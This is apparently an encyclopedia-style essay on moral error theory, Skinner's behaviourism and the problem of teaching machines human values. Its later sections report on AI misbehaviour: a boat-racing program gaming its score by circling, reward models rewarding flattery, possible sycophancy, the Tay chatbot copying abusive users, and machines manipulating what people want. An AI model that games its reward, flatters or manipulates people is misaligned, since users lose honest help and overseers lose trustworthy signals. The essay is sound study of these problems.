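Cuneo answered that the usual arguments against moral facts apply to epistemic facts as well. Mackie found it strange that an objective value should bind people whatever they want, but reasons for belief seem to bind people in the same way. If a woman watches clear film of her brother robbing a shop, most of us think she has a reason to believe he is guilty, even if she would much rather believe he is innocent. Harman said that we can explain someone's horror at the burning cat by her upbringing, without assuming that burning the cat was wrong. We can also explain why geologists believe the earth is old by the rocks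 they have seen and their training, without adding that they ought to believe it.

Someone who rejects moral facts for Mackie's or Harman's reasons has to explain why the same reasoning does not also rule out facts about what counts as evidence. Other arguments, such as the one from disagreement, apply more to morality than to evidence, because people disagree far more about euthanasia than about whether seeing a lamp is a reason to believe it is there. An error theorist who relies on disagreement can keep her epistemic norms, although her case against moral facts may be weaker as a result.

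Chris Heathwood suggested another difference in 2009. He thought that we can reduce epistemic facts, but not moral facts, to facts about probability. On this view, to say that evidence supports a claim is to say that it makes the claim probable. The girl's call makes a storm 82% probable, and the calculation did not contain the word "ought". If Heathwood is right, the second premise of the argument is false or harmless.

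But the calculation started from a probability of one half. Suppose a newcomer agrees about how often the girl is right and wrong but begins with a probability of one in a thousand that a storm is coming. After hearing her call, he should put the probability at only about 0.45%. His arithmetic is correct, so to say he is wrong about the storm, we have to criticise his starting point. We can do that for storms by pointing to the village's records, but we can't use records to defend a rule such as "The future will be like the past" without assuming the rule. Calling some starting points unreasonable also seems to be another way of saying what people ought to believe. The probability reply is therefore strongest where people already agree on a starting point.

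### Advice about how to reach a goal

A second reply accepts that there are epistemic norms but treats them as advice. On this view, "You ought to believe what the evidence supports" means that doing so is the way to get true beliefs or accurate predictions. Similarly, a carpenter can say "You ought to use a longer screw" without supposing that there are objective values. The philosopher W. V. Quine took this view in 1986, calling the normative part of the theory of knowledge a branch of engineering. He wrote that once the engineer has stated the goal, the advice becomes a description of what works.

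Thomas Kelly objected in 2003 that people have reasons to believe things they have no wish to know. Suppose someone has not seen a film and does not want to know how it ends. If a friend tells him the ending, he has a reason to believe it, although the belief serves none of his goals and frustrates one. Quine's defender might reply that the man still has a general interest in true beliefs, or that his friend's words make the ending probable and there is nothing more to having a reason. The first reply is weak because he would happily remain ignorant about this film. The second raises the question about starting points again.

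Someone who treats epistemic norms as advice about reaching goals can still say without contradiction that moral values are illusory. She can say that anyone who wants accurate beliefs should accept this, and most readers of a scientific argument do want them. But she can tell a person who prefers comfortable beliefs only that such beliefs will probably be false. And if this kind of advice is legitimate in science, it should be legitimate elsewhere, so she has to admit that people who want to live peacefully ought to keep their promises.

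Skinner's translation of "ought" is advice of this kind, and it gives strange results with beliefs. If we follow his sentence about loving one's neighbour, "You ought to believe that people have walked on the moon" would mean that your group approves of the belief and that you find approval reinforcing. That is false for a man whose friends all think the landings were faked. He would get more approval for denying them, so the translation implies that he ought to deny them.

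### Skinner on truth

Skinner would have answered that other consequences matter besides approval. In *About Behaviorism* he wrote that a statement is true to the extent that it helps the listener respond effectively to the situation it describes. He thought of scientific knowledge as a body of rules for effective action. Hayes and Brownstein place radical behaviourism in a tradition in which a statement is true if using it leads to "successful working", and agreement that it corresponds to events is not enough.

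This explains why the first girl's calls are better than the second's, since fishermen who act on them lose fewer boats. It also makes the man's opinion of the moon landings worse than his friends think, at least if he ever has to design a rocket. But a false statement can sometimes help people as much as a true one. A parent may tell a small child that a deep pond has no bottom. The statement is false, but it leads the child to respond effectively to the pond by keeping away from the water.

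The definition of truth as effective action does not produce a contradiction when applied to itself. It would be true if people who adopt it act more effectively. Skinner accepted something like this about his own work. Near the end of *Verbal Behavior*, he said that his way of talking about language seemed better to him, and asked whether he had told the reader the truth. He answered that a science of verbal behaviour probably makes no provision for truth or certainty, and added that we cannot even be certain of the truth of that.

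The remark is consistent and rather disarming, but it leaves a critic with no reason to accept behaviourism unless behaviourism helps him do something he wants to do. Skinner believed that it would, and pointed to better teaching and the prevention of war. Evidence can help show whether he was right.

Skinner's view of truth also makes it difficult to use behaviourism to show that values are illusory. If Ruse and Wilson are right that people cooperate better when they believe in objective duties, then by Skinner's standard that belief may have some claim to be true. Some behaviour analysts do not want to make claims about reality at all. *The Relevance of Metaphysics to Behavior Analysis* discusses the psychologist Dermot Barnes-Holmes, who took a position close to Skinner's and called it "a-ontological". This position would let behaviour analysts work without any particular view of what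 exists, so anyone who takes it has no basis for saying that values do not exist.

### Accepting the consequence

A few philosophers accept that there are no facts about what anyone ought to believe. In *Moral Error Theory* (2014), Jonas Olson accepted this for any "ought" that binds people whatever their goals or rules. He denied that this defeats his theory. An argument can have true premises and a conclusion that follows from them even if nobody has a duty to accept that conclusion. An error theorist can also say that a belief meets the standards of scientific inquiry without saying that everyone ought to follow those standards, just as we can say that a move breaks the rules of chess without saying that anyone ought to play chess.

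Bart Streumer went further in *Unbelievable Errors* (2017). He argued that all judgements about what people ought to do or believe are false, and that nobody, including him, can really believe this. To believe it, a person would have to believe that there is no reason to believe it, and he thinks people cannot believe something while thinking there is no reason to. He thinks this explains why people find the theory incredible, and denies that it makes the theory false. A person might still accept parts of the argument at different times without ever putting them all together.

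Both positions are consistent, and telling Olson and Streumer that they have no ultimate reason for their views would not refute either of them. Their critics may also beg the question, as Churchland's did, if they simply insist that evidence must involve a binding "ought". But someone who says that science has shown values to be illusory usually means that the rest of us are making a mistake if we keep believing in them. With this reply, Olson can say only that we are breaking the rules of inquiry, which matters to people who accept those rules, and Streumer cannot say that we ought to change our minds.

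### A limit on justification

Suppose that all the replies fail, and that evidence supports a claim only if people ought to believe it whatever their goals. Then nobody could be justified in believing that there are no true "ought" judgements of any kind. But there might still be none, in which case no belief would be justified, much as Malcolm thought there might have been a universe in which mechanism was true and nobody asserted it.

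Cuneo avoids this gap by adding that some beliefs are plainly justified. That seems right, and most people are surer of it than of any argument against moral facts. But the self-reference argument alone cannot establish it, so Cuneo is relying on how obvious it is that we have evidence for some things.

Even if some judgements about what we ought to believe are true, it does not follow that any judgements about how we ought to act are true. True judgements about belief would weaken Mackie's objection that binding requirements are too strange to exist, because some would exist. But a person could still hold that we ought to believe what the evidence supports and that we have no obligations to our neighbours. To show that cruelty is wrong, we would need a reason specific to cruelty.

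The argument therefore poses little problem for the toxicologist who does not believe in moral facts, if she keeps her standards of evidence. If she rejects those too, she can still measure the poison correctly and publish the figure. But if an official ignores the figure because he dislikes it, she cannot say that he still had a reason to believe it.

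## Whether machines can be given or taught human values

Engineers who train a machine have to decide what the training will reward, whether or not they believe in moral facts. Some of their methods resemble operant conditioning, so Skinner's question about how reinforcement relates to value has become a practical one.

### Reward functions and reinforcers

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The rule that assigns the numbers is the reward function. Suppose a program can press two buttons, and the reward function gives 1 for the left button and 0 for the right. The program keeps an estimate of the reward from each button, starting at 0, and after each press it moves that button's estimate a tenth of the way towards the actual reward. The estimate for the left button is 0.1 after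 one press and 0.19 after two. If the program usually presses the button with the higher estimate, it will soon press the left one nearly all the time, like a rat that gets food from only one of two levers.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel quotes a textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who write that the reward signal "defines what are the good and bad events for the agent". This is very close to Skinner's statement that good things are positive reinforcers. Sutton and Barto also compare rewards to pleasure and pain, which Skinner kept out of his definition.

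Skinner had to find out by experiment what reinforces a pigeon's behaviour. An engineer writes the reward function herself and builds a program that adjusts its behaviour to it, so she could reward pressing one button as easily as another. Food also stops reinforcing a pigeon's behaviour once the pigeon has eaten enough, but the program will keep pressing the button for ever unless she writes a limit into the reward function.

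Gabriel describes a program that researchers trained to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The program went round in circles, scoring highly without finishing the race. Circling was good for the program by Sutton and Barto's definition. The researchers could still see that something had gone wrong, because they wanted it to race and had used the score as a stand-in for racing. Their purpose came from outside the training, just as Rogers had said that the purpose of research comes from outside the research.

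### Learning from choices and ratings

Engineers can rarely write down everything they want, so many try to have the machine work it out from what people do, an approach called value learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. After observing a careful driver, for example, it might assign a higher value to keeping a safe distance than to saving time. It could then use those values on roads she has never driven.

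Developers of language models, which are programs trained to predict how a text continues, rely heavily on human ratings. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a second program, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the answers people prefer, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Some newer methods leave out the reward model but still use the comparisons.

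Ratings have much the same weakness as Verplanck's counts of opinions. They record which answers people approved of, but not why. A rater may approve of an answer because it is confident or flattering, so someone who wants honest answers can easily reward flattery without noticing.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 frequently cited papers on making AI systems act in line with human values. Most of the papers did not define values, and they relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and also found that definitions were varied, often shallow and sometimes missing. Preferences can conflict with values. A smoker who reaches for a cigarette twenty times a day prefers to smoke each time, but he may value his health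 more and wish he didn't want to smoke.

Some developers now ask a language model what a person would prefer, which is cheaper than asking the person. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether such estimates are consistent with one another. If a model estimates that a woman would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that she would swap the lamp for the clock if someone added $10. The researchers found that no single set of values could faithfully summarise the models' answers. People's own answers to such questions are often inconsistent too, so the models may be no worse than the people they stand in for. But a developer who uses the estimates may reach different conclusions about what the woman wants depending on which question he asks.

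### Why choices do not settle what someone values

Suppose a woman chooses cake over fruit 8 times in 10. A common assumption in value learning is that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. Let Δ*R* be how much more she values cake than fruit, and let *β* be how strongly differences in value affect her choices. If *β* is 0 she chooses at random, and if it is very large she almost always takes what she values more. The usual formula for the odds of choosing cake is

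odds = *e*^(*β* × Δ*R*).

Her odds are 8 to 2, or 4, so *β* × Δ*R* must be the natural logarithm of 4, which is about 1.39. Many pairs of numbers have that product:

| What she might be like | *β* | Δ*R* |
|---|---|---|
| A careful chooser who slightly prefers cake | 10 | 0.14 |
| An erratic chooser who strongly prefers cake | 0.5 | 2.77 |
| Someone who tends to pick what she values less | −10 | −0.14 |

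Watching her make another thousand choices would give a more accurate estimate of the product, but it would not separate the two numbers. If we knew how much she valued a pound, we could calculate *β* from her choices about money, but that would mean assuming something about her values in order to discover them.

The size of *β* does not matter if we only want to know which food she likes better and are sure that *β* is positive. But it does matter if we have to decide which of two people gets the last slice of cake, when each chooses cake 8 times in 10. One may care twenty times as much as the other, even though they choose cake equally often. Reward models commonly use the same formula with *β* set to 1 for every rater, which treats all raters as equally careful.

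The smoker is a fairly good example of the last row of the table, though that row may seem silly. If a machine assumes that he chooses what he values, it will bring him cigarettes.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's values into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. Their argument begins with these steps:

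1. A person's behaviour results from a reward function, which represents what the person values, together with a planner.
2. For any reward function at all, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour we observe. One such planner produces that behaviour whatever the person values.
3. So even someone who could predict everything a person will do could not rule out any reward function from the behaviour alone.

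Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose one explanation is that a man values health and pursues it fairly well. We can turn this into the explanation that he values illness and is fairly bad at getting it by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner. The shortest program that describes this second explanation is hardly any longer.

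Other simple explanations are just as useless. One is that the man values nothing and simply behaves as he does, and another is that he values doing exactly what he does at every moment, so he never makes a mistake. A believable account would be longer because it would have to describe his biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that they have not proved that every believable account must be complicated, and their results depend on using a reasonable computer language to measure length.

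Skinner might have been content with the man who values nothing and simply behaves, since he did not think that preferences lie behind people's choices. On that view, a complete record of the woman's choices between cake and fruit includes everything there is to know about what she prefers. This avoids the problem, but only by giving up the difference between what people value and what they tend to choose, which the smoker relies on when he says he wishes he could stop.

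Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They present this as a case of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". They also point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must already share some such assumptions. For example, if a man kicks a table leg, swears and hops about, everyone assumes he did not want to hurt his foot.

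Machines may be able to learn values if engineers supply good assumptions. Some of these can be ordinary claims about psychology, such as that people who swear after hurting themselves usually did not mean to get hurt. Others involve a judgement about what is worth doing. If a mountaineer underestimates the chance of dying on a climb, we can say that she has made a mistake by her own standards. If she knows the odds and goes anyway, calling her irrational means judging that the climb is not worth the risk.

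### Whether language models have preferences

Some researchers have asked instead what language models value after training. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that value systems have already emerged in them. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time by answering only "A" or "B", and presented each pair in both orders.

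The larger models' choices fitted a single ranking quite well. Such a ranking is impossible if a model prefers a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. In the largest models, the probability of finding such a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. The researchers could also predict much of the ranking from the models' internal activity. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

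For their best-known result, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between saving different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve to its choices. They calculated from the curve that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model never stated this ratio, and the researchers noted that it might deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

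Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the question had forced the result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 of the same countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the middle option, it again favoured some countries over others. This was not an exact replication of the earlier study, because they averaged the model's ratings instead of fitting curves. In a separate test with opinion surveys, changing only the layout of the answer options, for example by reversing their order, often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

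*Mind the Gap* (2026) extends this criticism to 24 models. When the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they gave one of those answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the questions about stated preferences.

These results do not show that the forced choices are meaningless. An employer may sincerely say that he has no preference between men and women and still hire the man whenever a male and a female applicant are equally good. GPT-4o's forced choices may likewise reveal a preference between countries, since they should have come out about even if it were completely indifferent. But consistent choices do not always reflect a preference. Some people always say "seven" when asked for a number between one and ten, without caring about seven. To tell whether GPT-4o is more like the employer or these people, we need to know whether its ranking affects anything else it does.

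It is also doubtful that each model has just one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the assumption that inconsistent choices are random noise around a single ranking. Suppose a model chooses to save a doctor over a teacher 70% of the time, and a teacher over a lawyer 80% of the time. Under many accounts of random noise, it should choose the doctor over the lawyer at least 80% of the time. The models' choices broke this rule in ways that noise alone did not explain, which suggests that the models switch between rankings.

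The test is weaker evidence against Mazeika and colleagues than it seems, because they allowed the value of some outcomes to vary more than others. An outcome whose value varies enormously will be chosen over almost any other about half the time, so a model with a single ranking of this kind can also break the rule. But if several rankings predict a model's choices better than one, it is misleading to say the model has a single value system.

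### Whether the preferences affect anything else

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do better work for outcomes they rank highly. They fitted rankings to seven models' choices about lives saved and government policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had held back for testing.

They then asked the same models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The instructions presented each task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better without knowing which outcome was attached to each.

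Over 8,400 comparisons, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time when ties were left out, a rate indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people did not produce better work than offering nothing.

The judges could detect better work. When the researchers added a direct appeal to try hard, the work won 76.8% of the time. When they told a model that it was "world-class" instead of "skilled", its work won 61.2% of the time. The models could therefore have done better work, but their ranking of outcomes did not lead them to do so.

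One comparison, however, showed that a described outcome can affect how well a model writes. When success would fund something plainly harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of the time against work with no outcome attached, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, which may explain the difference. They also cite an earlier study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

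The models never received the outcomes or learned from them, so the experiment was more like promising someone a reward than reinforcement in Skinner's sense. Zhou and Ackerman also could not afford to test the most advanced models, and preferences might affect something other than the quality of writing. Still, if a person said he would give almost anything to save a thousand lives, then put no more effort into saving them than into an ordinary essay, we would doubt what he said. On this evidence, the rankings in *Utility Engineering* are fairly stable patterns in answers to one kind of question, and the paper has not shown that they are values.

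### Values in real conversations

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, studied the values in Claude's replies to users in *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and removed those that were mainly about facts, which left 308,210. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude read the conversations and label the values in its replies. For example, if a user complained that his job did not suit him and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

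This produced 3,307 labels. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Some values depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when people wanted harmful or unethical material. When it supported a user's values, it expressed one of the same values about a fifth of the time, which could be sensible responsiveness or flattery.

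Huang and colleagues define a value as a consideration that appears to influence a reply. They identify values from patterns in the replies and do not claim to have found anything inside the model. By that definition they measured values, but someone who thinks that having a value means caring about something will say that they measured only output. "Helpfulness" may also be common because Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful and then used Claude to label the replies. Human reviewers agreed with nearly all of a sample of labels, which suggests that the labels described the text well but does not settle what the text expressed.

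Even on the more cautious reading, the study helps people decide whether to rely on Claude, because it describes how Claude usually behaves, which is also what a parent would want to know about a tutor. Claude's replies varied with the subject and the user, so a short questionnaire would have described them poorly.

### Copying people and choosing principles

Even a machine that learned exactly what people value might not behave as it should. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, warn against building machines that merely imitate what people do. They compare this to arguing that because few people tell the truth, it is ethical not to tell the truth. A machine that imitated people would be as honest as the average person, but engineers could build one on the principle that it should be honest.

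Kim and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, its replies began to match theirs, and Microsoft shut it down. Another example is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did, but Kim and colleagues suggest that it might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street.

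Someone could defend imitation by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues reply that most people cheat a little, and that machines that copied them would do harm. They also call the premise self-defeating, because people do not want all the values they observe in others, even for themselves.

Their reply works against having machines copy human behaviour, but not against having them share human values. A man who cheats on his taxes may think cheating is wrong and feel ashamed of it. A machine that shared his values would also disapprove of cheating, and it might not cheat. The premise is also not strictly self-defeating, since nothing in it removes the grounds for believing it. To act on the premise, though, engineers have to distinguish a person's values from their lapses, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described.

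Kim and colleagues prefer to start from principles and use observation only to apply them. One of their principles is that a plan is ethical only if the agent could rationally believe it would still work if everyone with the same reasons followed it. For example, a thief might plan to take a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with the same reasons did this, the shop would install better security and he could not get away with it, so the principle forbids the theft.

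They hoped such principles would remove the need to rely on moral intuitions. But suppose a woman swims at a beach at six in the morning because it is empty then. If everyone who wanted an empty beach did the same, it would not be empty, so the principle seems to forbid her swim. We know something is wrong with this result because we already think the swim is harmless. Starting from a principle makes the value judgement easier to see and argue about, but someone still has to make it.

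Gabriel similarly argues that engineers using any method that learns from behaviour still have to decide whose behaviour to use, whether to leave out cruel or fanatical people, and what to do when people disagree. He concludes that we cannot learn what machines ought to do by studying what people do or believe, because people could be mistaken.

Gabriel also criticises what he calls the "simple thesis", the idea that engineers can work out how to give a machine values and leave others to choose the values later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total, which suits moral theories that tell us to produce as much good as possible. It suits rights less well. Suppose a hospital program gains one point for each patient cured and loses 100 points for each person treated without consent. It will treat someone without consent whenever doing so cures more than 100 others. Raising the penalty to a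 million points only raises the number of cures needed to outweigh it. Engineers can try to forbid the act outright, but then they have to specify in advance what counts as consent, and Gabriel notes that such methods tend to respect limits only approximately.

Defenders of the simple thesis can reply that this was a problem with the tools of 2020. Developers can now write principles in ordinary language and train a model to follow them, as Anthropic does with Claude, so it is easier to tell a machine about rights. But developers still train models largely by rewarding some answers over others, and a model that can explain a right may still violate it when a task gives it a reason to. Gabriel said only that methods may influence which values engineers can build in. He thought leaving room for different values was a good aim, as long as engineers pursued it deliberately.

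### What the different views of value imply

Value learning does not require moral realism. A market researcher can find out that people value punctual trains without deciding whether punctuality is objectively good, and so could a machine. But people's attitudes must be stable enough for there to be something to learn. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values. If someone's answer depends entirely on which question came first, more data will not show what they really think.

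A machine could also change the attitudes it is supposed to learn. If engineers reward it for giving people what they want, it may get more reward by making them want something easier to provide. Skinner's happy slave would rate such a machine highly. To call this manipulation, we need some idea of what people valued that is not based only on their later behaviour.

The views of value differ over what would count as a mistake in the values a machine learns. Kim and colleagues mention that in 1838 a constitutional convention in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote. Suppose a machine had learned the majority's values perfectly. A moral realist can say that those values were wrong, and that the machine's values are therefore wrong too. An ethical naturalist who thinks that goodness is whatever makes lives go well can say the same, and could support it with evidence about the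 lives of the men who lost the vote. Street would look for a conflict between those values and the delegates' other values, such as their belief in government by consent, but if there were no conflict, she could not say that the delegates were mistaken.

An error theorist could build the machine as well as anyone, since what the delegates valued is a matter of fact. By her own theory, she could not truthfully say that their values were wrong, so she could not correct the machine on that ground. She could still point out that the delegates had false beliefs about black people, or that the machine had learned nothing from the people the vote affected. She could also refuse to build it because she hates what it would do.

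The realist's extra standard is hard to use because nobody can check a machine's values directly against the moral facts. In practice, a realist would mostly argue from other things that people believe, as an error theorist would argue from other things that they want. Gabriel thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept after thinking about them, rather than to find true moral principles. An error theorist could support this as a way of avoiding conflict, although she could not say that everyone ought to care about fairness.

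An error theorist and a realist would still disagree about when to stop looking for mistakes in the machine's values. If everyone accepted those values after careful thought, the error theorist would have little reason to keep looking, unless she expected people to change their minds. The realist would think that everyone might still be wrong, and would want the machine to remain easy to correct.
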